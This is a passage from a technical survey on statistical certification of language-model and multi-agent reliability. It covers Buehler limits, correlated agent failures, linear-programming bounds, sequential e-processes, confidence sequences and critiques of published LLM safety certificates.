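Treating all 456 runs as independent would give a limit of 0.66%, which is too optimistic. Because the same runs broke none of the seven rules, the 2.6% limit also applies to the chance of breaking at least one of them. Adding seven separate limits would give about 30%. The 2.6% and 30% figures would be valid certificates only if someone had chosen these seven rules before seeing the results.

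### Buehler limits

Sometimes evaluators cannot score every requirement on the same answers, because different teams may run different test suites or a requirement may need special prompts. Reliability engineers have a similar problem with series systems, which work only if every component works. They may have tested each component but not the whole system. In 1957 the statistician Robert Buehler published a way to bound the product of two success rates without first bounding each one.

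Li (2026), in *Certified computation of Buehler confidence limits for system reliability*, describes the general method:

1. Before testing, choose a score that ranks all possible test results from worst to best, such as the product of the observed pass rates.
2. For each possible set of true component reliabilities, calculate the probability of a result at least as good as the one observed.
3. Keep the sets for which this probability is above δ.
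4. Report the lowest system reliability among the sets that remain.

If the true reliabilities remain in step 3, the reported limit can't be above the true system reliability. They drop out only if the true system would do at least as well as the observed result with probability at most δ. Such a result occurs with probability at most δ, so the limit is valid. With one component, it is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit. For a given ranking of results, it is the highest valid limit that never falls as results improve.

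In Li's main example, one component passes all 6 of its tests and another passes all 8, and δ is 0.1. Splitting δ gives separate limits of 0.05^(1/6) = 0.607 and 0.05^(1/8) = 0.688, whose product is 0.417. Buehler's limit is much higher. If the true reliabilities are r₁ and r₂, the probability of a perfect result is

r₁⁶ · r₂⁸ ≤ (r₁ · r₂)⁶.

The chance that every test passes can be above 0.1 only if r₁ · r₂ is above 0.1^(1/6) = 0.681, so 0.681 is the lower limit on r₁ · r₂. Six clean tests of the whole system would give the same limit, because in the worst case the second component is perfect and all the unreliability is in the first, which had fewer tests. If the components instead pass 4 of 6 and 7 of 8 tests, Buehler's limit is 0.315, compared with 0.144 from splitting δ.

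The same formula applies to 100 requirements with 299 clean tests each, and gives a joint rate of at least 0.05^(1/299) = 0.990. However, it multiplies the reliabilities, so it assumes that violations are independent of one another within an answer. The certifier can drop this assumption by running one more test per requirement. Suppose the joint violation rate is above 1%. Then the separate rates v₁, …, v₁₀₀ must add up to more than 0.01, so the chance of 300 clean tests for every requirement is

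(1 − v₁)³⁰⁰ · … · (1 − v₁₀₀)³⁰⁰ ≤ exp(−300 · (v₁ + … + v₁₀₀)) < exp(−3) ≈ 0.0498.

This requires only that the test samples are independent, which the tester can ensure by drawing them separately. Violations can be related in any way when the assistant is in use.

| Method for a joint violation rate of at most 1% | Clean tests per requirement | Answers in total |
|---|---|---|
| Add 100 separate limits | 76,000 | 7.6 million |
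| All-pass rule with a threshold of 0.01% each | 30,000 | 3 million |
| One calculation for 100 separate samples | 300 | 30,000 |
| Score every requirement on the same answers | 299 | 299 |

Most of the 76,000 therefore comes from bounding each requirement separately, and only a small part comes from allowing for unknown dependence. The choice of method also affects how often good assistants pass. If each of the 100 violation rates is 0.001%, the assistant passes each of the last two tests at least 74% of the time. It would practically never pass the first two, because even 3 million tests would contain about 30 violations on average.

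Buehler limits are harder to compute when some tests fail. Step 4 searches for a minimum, and a search that misses it gives a limit that is too high. In Li's example, a search that stopped at reliabilities of 0.85 and 0.85 would give a limit of 0.7225. If the true reliabilities were 0.8 and 0.9, the system reliability would be 0.72 and a perfect result would occur 11.3% of the time, so the limit would be wrong more often than the allowed 10%. Li avoids this by subdividing the space of reliabilities, so that stopping early can only make the limit too low. The certifier could subdivide q0's interval for R1 in much the same way. The published tests cover only one and two components, and Li says the main unsolved difficulty is the number of components.

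### How often two agents fail together

Developers often estimate the reliability of a system of several language-model agents by multiplying the agents' separate pass rates, which assumes that the agents pass or fail independently. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, who are independent researchers, tested this assumption in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, an August 2026 preprint. One agent handled a retail or financial task and passed its work to a second agent. Each had a contract, such as applying a refund policy correctly or including a mandatory disclaimer. A program scored both agents, so errors by a language-model judge could not create a false association between their results.

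Bhardwaj and colleagues recorded their hypotheses, sample sizes and criteria for failure before collecting data from 18,000 missions. The first agent was always Mistral Small 24B. The second was another copy of it, a smaller model from the same vendor (Ministral 8B), or a model from a different vendor (Gemma 3 12B), with 6,000 missions for each choice.

When the two agents were copies of the same model, both failed on 2,177 missions, only the first failed on 189, only the second failed on 52, and both passed on 3,582. Both failed on 90% of the 2,418 missions where at least one did. They failed together on 36.3% of all missions, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures had been independent.

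| Second agent | Share of failures that were joint | Odds ratio | Both pass, if independent | Both pass, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 90.0% | 784 | 0.381 | 0.597 |
| Same vendor, different model | 73.6% | 131 | 0.299 | 0.481 |
| Different vendor | 79.5% | 107 | 0.392 | 0.583 |

The odds ratio is the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed, divided by the same odds when the first has passed. It would be 1 if the failures were independent. When one agent fails much more often than the other, the share of failures that involve both agents is automatically lower, but the odds ratio isn't.

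The association was significantly stronger with two copies of the same model than with either alternative. Bhardwaj and colleagues also predicted that a different vendor would weaken it further, but the data did not support this. The odds ratio was slightly lower with a different vendor, but the 95% interval for the difference included no difference. The share of joint failures was higher with a different vendor, because Ministral failed on 51% of missions, including many that its partner passed. The experiment used only one model of each kind, so this null result doesn't show that vendors never matter. The alternatives also differed from Mistral Small in ability, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of using a different model from that of using a better or worse one.

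Part of the 90% may have come from the handoff, because a bad result from the first agent makes the second agent's task harder. The same researchers ran smaller experiments in which agents never saw each other's output. Pairs that used the same model still failed together on 83–85% of the missions where either failed, so failures can be strongly associated even without a handoff.

### Chains and backups

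For two agents with pass rates p₁ and p₂, the chance that both pass is

P(both pass) = p₁p₂ + c,

where c is the covariance of their results. The chance that both fail contains the same term:

P(both fail) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + c.

When agents tend to fail together, c is positive, and multiplying rates underestimates both the probability that both pass and the probability that both fail. In a chain, where both agents must pass, multiplication therefore underestimates the system's pass rate. With two copies of Mistral Small, the product was 0.381 and the observed rate was 0.597, just below the Fréchet ceiling of 0.606. The preprint sometimes describes multiplication as unsafe for pipelines in general, but its formula shows that multiplication is conservative for a two-agent chain with positive dependence.

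Suppose two agents with the same counts worked side by side, one as a backup, so that the system failed only when both agents failed. Multiplying their failure rates, which assumes independence, overstates the system's success rate. It gives 85.4% of missions, while the counts give 63.7%. The better agent alone passed 62.9%, so the backup adds less than one percentage point.

Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) found in *More Agents, More Reliable?* that even combining different models may add little reliability. Three models read web pages about chemicals and listed the hazard statements for each, and a vote kept the statements that a majority reported. For chemicals with several hazard statements, the best model failed on 0 of 70 runs, the middle one on 7 of 69 and the worst on 30 of 70. The vote failed on 1 of 70, so it protected against the weakest model but did not clearly beat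 the best one. This part of the study used only seven chemicals, so the evidence is limited.

Tunctürk and colleagues also allow for a voting step that can itself fail. If it fails with probability v, and too many models fail with probability w, then the system fails with probability

v + (1 − v) · w.

Adding models can reduce w but can't bring the total below v. In their estimates, a voting step that failed 5% of the time would make the system about as unreliable as the middle model alone.

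### Bounding the joint rate with a linear program

Sometimes testers know more than the separate pass rates but have never scored all the requirements together. For example, they may have scored both requirements in every pair on the same answers. The problem of finding the tightest possible bounds from such partial information goes back to the logician George Boole. *Boole's probability bounding problem, linear programming aggregations, and nonnegative quadratic pseudo-Boolean functions* (2021) describes how Theodore Hailperin turned it into a linear program, which minimises or maximises a weighted sum subject to linear constraints.

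The unknowns are the probabilities of every pattern of met and violated requirements. Suppose an assistant meets each of three requirements on 90% of answers and each pair on 84%. By symmetry, we can give all patterns with the same number of met requirements the same probability. Let t be the share of answers that meet all three. The answers that meet exactly two particular requirements make up 0.84 − t, because 84% meet that pair and t of those also meet the third. The other shares follow in the same way:

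| Pattern | Probability | If t = 0.78 | If t = 0.82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three met | t | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Exactly two met, for each pair | 0.84 − t | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Exactly one met, for each requirement | t − 0.78 | 0 | 0.04 |
| None met | 0.82 − t | 0.04 | 0 |

No probability can be negative, so the pair data require t, the chance that all the parts hold at once, to lie between 0.78 and 0.82. The separate rates alone would allow anything from 0.70 to 0.90. Multiplying the separate rates gives 0.729, which is below the range the pair data allow.

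If each of three requirements has pass rate p and each pair has joint pass rate q, the chance that all three hold is at least 2q − p, or 0 if that is negative. The formula also shows that multiplying pass rates can overestimate the joint rate when there are more than two requirements. Suppose three agents each pass 60% of missions and each pair passes 38% together, slightly more than the 36% expected under independence. All three might then pass together on only 16% of missions, below the product of 21.6%.

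To turn the linear program into a certificate, Bhardwaj and colleagues compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for each measured rate, dividing δ among the intervals. They then find the lowest joint rate consistent with all the intervals. As with any confidence box, this rate is a valid lower bound with probability at least 1 − δ, assuming only that the missions are independent draws from the same distribution.

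They tried this on four copies of one model, using 717 missions. All four copies passed on 53.28% of these missions.

| Rates used | Range if the observed rates were exact | Certified floor |
|---|---|---|
| 4 single rates and 6 pairs | 0.5077 to 0.5565 | 0.2455 |
| The same, plus 4 triples | 0.5272 to 0.5342 | 0.4116 |

Adding the triples raised the certified floor by almost 17 percentage points. Nearly all of the remaining gap between 0.4116 and 0.5328 comes from sampling error, because exact single, pair and triple rates would determine the joint rate to within 0.007. The floor has to allow for the least favorable combination of values within the 14 intervals.

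For these data, a direct count would have been better. All four copies passed on 382 of the 717 missions, and the one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson limit for that count is about 0.50. That calculation, like the sequential certificate in the same preprint, requires observing the whole system's result. The linear program is useful when only parts of the system have run together.

The number of patterns doubles with each new requirement. Four requirements have 16 patterns, while 100 have about 10^30, far too many for a direct calculation. The 2021 paper on Boole's problem gives bounds that a computer can calculate much faster from single and pair rates. A certifier can instead bound small groups of requirements and combine the results, but the resulting floor is looser.

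### Fitting a model of dependence

A statistician might prefer to fill in the missing information with a model, and a common choice is the one-factor Gaussian copula. It gives each component a hidden, normally distributed score that combines a shared factor with the component's own random variation. The component passes or fails depending on which side of a threshold its score falls. The pass rates for single components and pairs are enough to fit the model, which then predicts how often all components pass together.

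The prediction can be wrong even if the model fits the pass rates for single components and pairs perfectly. In an example from Bhardwaj and colleagues, three components each pass 60% of the time, and each pair passes 46.5% of the time. The fitted model predicts that all three pass 39.2% of the time. The linear program allows anything from 33.0% to 46.5%, and more data on single components and pairs can't show which value is right.

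A simulation, repeated 200 times at each sample size, drew data from the distribution with the lowest joint rate, 33.0%, and computed a 95% lower limit from the fitted model by bootstrap. A control followed the same procedure with data from the Gaussian model itself.

| Missions | Coverage when the model is wrong | Coverage when the model is right |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.36 | 0.95 |
| 500 | 0.07 | 0.96 |
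| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.96 |
| 2,000 | 0.01 | 0.94 |

More data made the wrong model's limit less reliable. The model's prediction is 0.062 too high at any sample size. The bootstrap subtracts a margin for sampling error, and in small samples that margin is sometimes large enough to bring the limit below the true value. The margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so with 2,000 missions the limit was too high in 198 of 200 repetitions. The floor from the linear program was correct in all 1,600 repetitions, including the control.

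This simulation uses the least favourable distribution that matches the single and pair rates, so it doesn't show how wrong such models usually are. In the data from four copies of one model, any statistical model that matched the observed single and pair rates exactly would have predicted a joint rate of at most 0.557, only 0.024 above the observed rate. But a certifier who has only single and pair rates can't check whether the error is that small. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore report the fitted model's limit as a diagnostic and certify only the floor from the linear program.

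## Repeated testing and choices made after seeing the data

The methods so far assume that the certifier decided in advance which system to test, how many answers to collect and which requirements to check. If any of these choices depends on the results, a correctly computed bound can fail with probability much greater than δ, as happened on a small scale with AVOIR's data-chosen split. The certifier can prevent this by using separate data for choosing and certifying, or by using bounds that stay valid however often the certifier checks them.

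### Stopping when the result looks good

Bhardwaj and colleagues describe a team that watches a reliability dashboard and ships its product when the number looks good enough. Suppose a tester does the same with R3, running prompts one at a time and issuing a certificate as soon as the one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson limit for the harmful-output rate is at most 2%. If the true rate is barely above 2%, the chance of a false certificate grows as follows:

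| Prompts so far | Harmful answers allowed | Chance of a false certificate by this point |
|---|---|---|
| 149 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 236 | 1 | 7.5% |
| 313 | 2 | 9.3% |

Each row on its own is a valid test with an error of at most 5%, but the tester can try all of them. A tester willing to continue to 2,000 prompts would issue a false certificate more than 20% of the time. Collecting more data raises this rate, because every extra prompt gives the tester another chance to stop.

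### Retesting and tuning on the same data

Suppose the assistant gives 60 harmful answers in 2,000 and fails R3. The developer adds a filter that blocks only those 60 prompts and reruns the test. The count falls to 0 and the 95% upper limit to 0.15%, but the true rate is still about 3%, because new users will rarely send those 60 prompts. Clopper–Pearson assumes that the developer finalized the system before anyone drew the prompts. Rewording a system prompt or moving a filter's threshold until the test passes violates the same assumption less obviously.

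For this reason, UMass requires entirely new safety data after a Seldonian algorithm returns "No Solution Found". New data makes each test valid on its own, but the chance of a false pass still grows with the number of tests. If five successive versions all violate the limit and each is tested on new data at δ = 0.05, the chance that at least one passes can reach 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%.

To limit the chance of ever issuing a false certificate, the certifier can give attempt number j the share

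δⱼ = 6δ/(π²j²).

These shares add up to at most δ, however many attempts there are, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. *Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift* (2025) uses this schedule for a test that restarts while a model is writing. With δ = 0.05, the first attempt gets 0.030, the second 0.0076 and the tenth 0.0003. If no answers are harmful, certifying R3 takes 173 prompts on the first attempt, 242 on the second and 401 on the tenth, compared with 149 for a single planned test.

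The certifier can use these shares on the same data if the developer learns only whether each version passed, and testing ends at the first pass. Each later version can then depend on the data only through the fact that all earlier versions failed. The developer's plan therefore allows only one possible version for each attempt, and the union bound covers all of them. If the developer sees scores or failed prompts, the number of possible versions is practically unlimited and the argument no longer works. UMass lists smarter ways of reusing safety data as an open problem.

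### Changing the requirements after seeing the results

For an all-pass certificate, the certifier can test every requirement at the full δ only because it publishes nothing if any requirement fails. Suppose R3 fails and the certifier drops it, then publishes a certificate for "R1 and R2". The certifier is now publishing whatever passed, which requires splitting δ across the requirements. Without the split, an assistant that violates all three requirements could receive a false certificate with probability up to 15%.

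Adding a requirement can be just as harmful. Suppose each test campaign covers 20 topics with 100 prompts each, and the true harmful-output rate is 3% in every topic. In 62% of campaigns, at least one topic produces no harmful outputs, which gives it a 95% upper limit of 2.95%, just below the true rate. A certifier who then adds a requirement for the topic with the fewest harmful outputs would publish a false limit in all of those campaigns.

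With a confidence box, the certifier can add, drop or rewrite requirements over the same base quantities after seeing the data, because the box covers every formula at once. A new base quantity needs its own share of δ, which the certifier can reserve in advance. Bhardwaj and colleagues tried this with their linear program, reserving shares for 14 rates while using only 10. This lowered the certified floor from 0.2455 to 0.2357, but adding the other four rates later could never lower it further.

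The same researchers also changed their measure of association after seeing the data. They based their main comparison on the odds ratio after noticing that the measure they had registered in advance was sensitive to differences in failure rates. They disclose the change and report both measures, so readers can check that two copies of the same model show the strongest association on either one.

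### Separating selection from the safety test

Seldonian algorithms choose a model using candidate data and test it on separate safety data, so a developer can tune the system freely on the candidate data without invalidating the test. To find a model that is likely to pass, UMass' *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm* predicts the test result by applying the test's formula to the candidate data, with the sample size of the safety data. These predictions tend to be too optimistic, probably because the search finds models that fit the candidate data by luck. The paper doubles the width of the interval used in the prediction, which it calls a hack. A poor prediction leads to more failed tests but not more false certificates, because the choice of model doesn't depend on the safety data.

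For a language model, any prompt that influenced the developer's choices belongs to the candidate data. A larger candidate set gives a better model but leaves fewer prompts for the safety test, which widens the test's intervals. UMass leaves open how best to divide the data.

### Betting against a violation

A certifier who wants to check results continuously can use an e-process. It works like the wealth of a bettor who can't expect to make money if the system violates the requirement.

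For R3, let y be 1 for a harmless answer and 0 for a harmful one. The requirement is violated if harmless answers make up less than p₀ = 0.98 of the total. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1, and after n answers the wealth is

Eₙ = (1 + λ₁(y₁ − p₀)) · (1 + λ₂(y₂ − p₀)) · … · (1 + λₙ(yₙ − p₀)).

Each bet λ lies between 0 and 1/p₀. The bettor must choose it before seeing the next score, but can use all the earlier ones. If the assistant violates R3, each factor averages at most 1 given the past, so the wealth can't grow on average. Ville's inequality then gives

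P(Eₙ ≥ 1/δ for some n) ≤ δ.

Suppose δ is 0.05 and the bettor stops when their wealth reaches 20. The average final wealth is at most 1, so at most one run in 20 can end with a wealth of 20 or more. The certifier can therefore check the wealth after every answer and issue a certificate as soon as it reaches 20.

A good bet for an assistant with a harmful-output rate of 1% is λ = 0.51. Each harmless answer then multiplies the wealth by about 1.0102, and each harmful answer halves it. With no harmful answers, the wealth reaches 20 after 296 prompts. With a true rate of 1%, it takes about 960 prompts on average. A planned test with a single look needs about 970 prompts to give the same assistant an 80% chance of passing, so continuous checking takes about as many prompts when the bet suits the assistant. With the 20 harmful answers in 2,000 from the running example, the wealth ends at about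 510, and R3 passes.

The bets can use any past information, even if it is unreliable. In *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026), they may depend on scores from a reward model, which rates answers. A bad reward model can delay the certificate but can't invalidate it. *CELEUS* (2026) uses e-processes for evaluations where labels are expensive and the tester obtains them only for selected samples.

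E-processes also work with the intersection-union test. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) uses this combination to certify that a given answer is the one a language model gives most often. For "R1 and R2 and R3", the certifier can run one e-process per requirement, each at the full δ, and issue the certificate once every process has reached 20, even if they reach it at different times.

### The experiment with 8,000 streams

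Bhardwaj and colleagues tested their software on 8,000 simulated streams of 500 missions each. The success rate was exactly 0.8, the highest rate that should not earn a certificate. They tried six fixed bets at δ = 0.05, and the highest rate of false certificates was 0.0471.

Among the streams that reached the threshold, the mean crossing time ranged from 14.6 missions for the largest bet to 403.9 for the smallest. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe this as a 28-fold difference in detection time. But all these crossings were false certificates, so the times don't show how long a good system would take to reach the threshold. The last column below gives our calculation for a system that succeeds on 90% of missions.

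| Bet λ | Effect of a success on wealth | Effect of a failure on wealth | Mean time to a false certificate, in missions | Mean time for a 90% system, in missions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | × 1.025 | × 0.90 | 403.9 | about 260 |
| 0.625 | × 1.125 | × 0.50 | 84.0 | about 80 |
| 1.2375 | × 1.2475 | × 0.01 | 14.6 | usually never certified |

The largest bet loses 99% of the wealth at every failure, so the wealth rarely reaches 20 unless a stream begins with 14 successes in a row. A 90% system does that 23% of the time, and its chance of ever getting a certificate is below 30%. This makes the largest bet a poor choice, even though it has the shortest crossing times. The middle bet is the best for a 90% system, and it reproduces the sequential test that the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945.

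A certifier who doesn't know the true rate can run several bets and average their wealth, which gives another valid e-process. With five bets, the average is at least a fifth of the best bet's wealth, so the certifier can issue the certificate no later than when the best bet's wealth reaches 100.

### Outcomes copied from one coin flip

Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that their certificate allows missions to depend on each other. For a system that should fail certification, it requires the chance of success on the next mission to be at most p₀ given everything seen so far. A long-run success rate of at most p₀ isn't enough.

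In the counterexample, p₀ is 0.5, every bet is 1, and a single fair coin flip decides the outcome of every mission. Each mission, considered alone, succeeds with probability 0.5. If the coin lands heads, every mission succeeds and multiplies the wealth by 1.5. After eight missions the wealth is 1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6, so the system gets a false certificate half the time instead of 5% of the time. The condition fails at the second mission because anyone who has seen the first outcome knows all the others.

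Something similar could happen in an AI evaluation if the test software repeatedly returned a stored answer, or if the tester sent many near-copies of one prompt. Drawing every prompt independently from the specified distribution avoids the problem, as long as the assistant doesn't change during the test.

### Confidence sequences for several quantities

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals C₁, C₂, …, one for each sample size, that satisfies

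P(Cₙ contains the true value for every n) ≥ 1 − δ.

*Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (2026) explains how to build one from bets. For each possible value m of the unknown average, a bettor bets that m is wrong, and the interval keeps every m against which the wealth is still below 1/δ:

Cₙ = {m : Eₙ(m) < 1/δ}.

The true value is excluded only if the wealth from betting against it reaches 1/δ, and by Ville's inequality the probability that this ever happens is at most δ. Bets in this construction can be positive or negative, because the true average may be above or below the candidate value m.

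For a compound specification, the certifier can combine several sequences as follows:

1. Divide δ among the base quantities, giving each of the six in the running example 0.05/6.
2. Compute a confidence sequence for each quantity.
3. After any new answer, treat the current six intervals as a confidence box and carry them through the formulas.
4. Stop at any time, and certify if every requirement holds throughout the box.

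The union bound implies that, with probability at least 0.95, all six sequences contain their true values at every sample size. When they do, every limit computed from them is also correct, no matter when the certifier computes it. The six sample sizes can differ and can depend on the results. For example, most of the uncertainty in R1 comes from q1, so the certifier can keep adding labelled compliant answers until the lower limit for θ is high enough.

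### Pointwise and uniform monitors

Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, build monitors that update an interval after every decision, and they distinguish two guarantees:

- A pointwise monitor satisfies P(the interval at time t is correct) ≥ 1 − δ for each time t.
- A uniform monitor satisfies P(the intervals at all times are correct) ≥ 1 − δ.

Suppose a monitor tracks a fair coin with an ordinary 95% Hoeffding interval, recomputed after each flip. At any time chosen in advance, the interval is correct with probability at least 95%. But if the monitor runs forever, the interval is certain to be wrong at some point. Someone who acts on the first alarm therefore needs a uniform guarantee, which limits the probability that the interval is ever wrong.

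Henzinger and colleagues ran only pointwise monitors in their experiments, so they didn't measure any uniform widths. Their formulas give these half-widths for a single rate at δ = 0.05:

| Observations | Pointwise | Uniform, one share of δ per time | Uniform, stitched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.095 | 0.093 |
| 100,000 | 0.0043 | 0.0117 | 0.0098 |

The third column gives time t the share 6δ/(π²t²), the same schedule as for repeated attempts. If the share instead halved at every step, the half-width would never fall below 0.58. Stitching divides the times into blocks of increasing length and gives each block one share, so it needs far fewer shares.

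Henzinger and colleagues combine quantities using the union bound and interval arithmetic. For R2, this means two stitched sequences, each with a δ of 0.025. If the observed refusal gap stayed at 0.015, R2 would pass after about 33,000 answers in each language, compared with about 7,200 for a single planned look with Hoeffding intervals. Betting sequences should need much less data because they can adapt to the low refusal rates.

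Not every published formula of this kind is valid. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) stops sampling once an interval around a model's violation rate settles the question, and gives the half-width as

√(ln(2·log₂(2n)/δ) / (2n)).

At n = 2,000 and δ = 0.05, this is 0.039, compared with 0.030 for a single look. But the formula in effect gives the k-th doubling of the sample size a share of δ proportional to 1/k, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. If the true rate is 50%, the interval is certain to exclude it eventually, although this could take an extremely long time. Shares proportional to 1/k² would have a finite sum.

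Dependence between observations can increase the amount of data needed much more than continuous checking does. In one simulation by Henzinger and colleagues, a bank decides on loans, and the monitor observes only part of the process. The pointwise monitor would need about 4 billion observations to estimate one measure of bias to within 0.1, and about a trillion to estimate the difference in approval rates between two groups. The second figure is higher because the formula contains divisions, for which interval arithmetic gives loose bounds. Both are so large because the monitor relies on a very cautious upper bound on how long the process takes to become nearly independent of its starting state. In a smaller example, replacing such a bound of about 205 steps with a sharper one of 7.45 makes the intervals about five times narrower.

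Some monitors have no error allowance. *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues) presents a tool that raises an alarm when the observed gap between two groups exceeds a threshold. It can smooth estimates when data are scarce, but it doesn't compute confidence intervals. Without smoothing, if two groups of 100 people both have a true approval rate of 50%, the observed gap exceeds a threshold of 0.05 about 44% of the time. The tool is useful for finding patterns to investigate, but its alarms don't establish a violation at a stated δ.

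### Changes after testing

Confidence sequences and e-processes let the certifier stop testing at any time, but they still describe only the system and prompts it tested. Bhardwaj and colleagues limit their certificate to one distribution of missions, one set of model versions and one arrangement of agents. A model upgrade invalidates the certificate, and they do not estimate how quickly a certificate becomes unreliable as conditions drift.

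Their software keeps a certificate in force once the wealth has reached the threshold. In one check, a process crossed the threshold at mission 14 and kept its certificate even after the researchers fed it 340 failures in a row. This is correct for a system that never changes, because Ville's inequality already allows for every later look at the data. In a deployed system, however, 340 consecutive failures would be overwhelming evidence of a change, so an operator needs a separate rule for withdrawing certificates.

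An unchanged assistant can stop meeting a requirement when its users change. Suppose an assistant gives harmful answers to 0.5% of ordinary prompts and 20% of risky ones. If 2.5% of prompts are risky, the overall rate is about 1%, and R3 holds. If the risky share rises to 10%, the rate becomes 2.45%, and R3 fails. The certifier can't detect this increase from the original test data.

Continued sampling can reveal a change in the true rate. If the rate is constant, then with probability at least 1 − δ, all the intervals in a confidence sequence contain it and therefore overlap. If a later interval doesn't overlap an earlier one, the certifier can conclude at that confidence level that the rate has changed. But detection may be slow, because the later intervals are still calculated from all the old answers as well as the new ones. After a known change, such as a new model version, the certifier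 should start a new sequence with its own share of δ.

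## What current certificates of language-model behavior cover

Published certificates for language models mostly bound one rate at a time. Studies that test models against documents with dozens or hundreds of rules usually report averages and have too few prompts per rule to certify any rule separately. Someone who wants one verdict on a compound specification must therefore still combine the parts and allow for errors that more test data would not reveal, such as a judge misreading a rule.

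### Certificates for a single rate

*Lumos* includes six example driving specifications for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. A simulator draws random road scenes, and a program compares the model's answers with the known truth. The specifications cover three tasks (deciding whether to brake, deciding whether a right turn is possible and recognising an obstacle), each in clear weather and in heavy rain. Each specification is tested on 200 scenes and has its own 95% Clopper–Pearson interval. For right turns, the interval for the model Qwen2-VL was 78–88% correct in clear weather and 3–10% in heavy rain. The reported accuracy of 83.2% in clear weather isn't possible with 200 answers, but it would fit 208 correct out of 250.

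The six specifications are not combined, although they make more sense together. A right turn is possible in every right-turn scene, and the correct answer to the obstacle question is always "no", so a model that always answers "yes" would score perfectly on right turns and zero on obstacles. A certifier could require all six specifications and test each at the full δ. But to publish all six intervals with 95% joint confidence, each would need to be about 1.35 times as wide.

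The language allows "and" inside a single observation. In one example, a three-turn conversation counts as safe only if all three answers are safe. The three answers are scored jointly, so the certifier needs to bound only one rate.

Another set of examples tests whether a model keeps an email address private when random jailbreak instructions precede the request. For each of 50 prompts, a separate program computes guaranteed lower and upper limits on the probability that the address stays private, over all possible answers. *Lumos* averages these limits and adds a sampling margin from the empirical Bernstein inequality, which holds for any scores between 0 and 1. It splits δ equally between the overall lower and upper limits.

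With 50 prompts, the usual form of this inequality has a margin of at least 0.21 on each side, so the lower limit for a model that never revealed an address could be at most 0.79. The interval of Ming and colleagues would give a lower limit of 0.93 for the same data.

The headline result is that, with 95% confidence, the model Qwen-3 has at least a 24% chance of revealing an address. The 24% matches 1 minus 0.76, where 0.76 is the average of the upper limits from ten specifications. Each limit has a 0.025 probability of failing, so the union bound guarantees only 75% confidence in their average. The real confidence is probably much higher, because the margins are wide and one limit can fail without making the average wrong, but the calculation doesn't establish 95%.

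### Guaranteed lower limits for one prompt

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. The randomness comes from the model, which can answer the same prompt differently each time.

A language model writes one token, or piece of a word, at a time, and gives a probability for each possible next token. Its possible answers form a tree, and multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the probability of that answer. The method searches the tree for harmful answers, using patterns in the model's internal activity to choose promising branches. When a partial answer is already harmful, the method adds its probability to a running total and stops following that branch. The total never exceeds the probability of harm, even if the search misses most of the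 harmful answers.

In one experiment with Llama 3.2 3B, the search generated 1,000 tokens and found a lower limit of about 4 in 10 million on the probability of a harmful answer. Ordinary sampling with the same number of tokens found no harmful answers, and its 95% Clopper–Pearson interval ran from 0 to 5.2%. The search proved that harmful answers were possible, but it couldn't reduce the upper limit. A certificate for R3 needs an upper limit, so this method can show that a model fails a very strict safety requirement but not that it meets one.

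Guaranteed limits are easy to combine because they use none of the error allowance. If a specification covers 100 listed prompts with known frequencies, averaging their lower limits, weighted by frequency, gives a guaranteed lower limit for the whole set. Nazeri and colleagues leave general distributions of prompts to future work.

### Certificates for judges

Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, bound the error rate of a judge that labels answers as safe or unsafe. They train the judge and certify it on the same labelled answers. This would ordinarily invalidate the certificate, because the data influenced the choice of judge. PAC-Bayes bounds account for that choice because they are looser for more complicated judges.

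In this case the method works much like a union bound over every judge training could produce. Training changes only a small set of numbers, called an adaptor, which a program compresses into a string of bits. Before anyone sees the data, each possible string gets a share of δ that roughly halves with every extra bit. The shares add up to at most δ, so the limit is valid whichever judge training selects. A shorter string gets a larger share and therefore a narrower margin.

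One version of the paper's adaptor needs only 80 bits. With Hoeffding's inequality and the paper's allowance for encoding the length, the margin would be about 0.20 for the smallest sample in the study (792 labelled answers) and 0.01 for the largest (300,567). The study itself uses a tighter inequality. Standard adaptors need at least 800,000 bits, and their certificates were vacuous even with the largest sample.

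On that largest sample, the best certified upper bounds on the judges' error rates range from 0.169 to 0.226, depending on the judge. Most of each bound is the judge's observed error and the statistical margin is small, so more data would not lower the bounds much.

These figures would be too high for R1. The judge's approval rate p can differ from the true compliance rate θ by at most the judge's overall error rate, because only mislabeled answers make the two rates differ. If p is at least 0.92 and the error rate is at most 0.169, then θ is at least 0.75. The certifier would need to limit the judge's error rate to about 0.02 to show in this way that θ is at least 0.90. R1's formula gives a better bound because it uses q0 and q1 separately.

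The certificate also applies only to answers from the same source. Lamb and colleagues say it needs recalculating if the generating model, decoding settings, system prompt or distribution of prompts changes.

### Tests against developers' own specifications

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models against 118 statements of how a model should behave, taken from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google documents. GPT-4.1 wrote test prompts for each statement, and the researchers kept 20 per statement, spread evenly over a judge's scores so that they would produce both compliant and non-compliant answers. They measured how often each developer's model followed that developer's document, with the same model as judge. Average compliance was 0.816 for Anthropic, 0.759 for OpenAI and 0.64 for Google.

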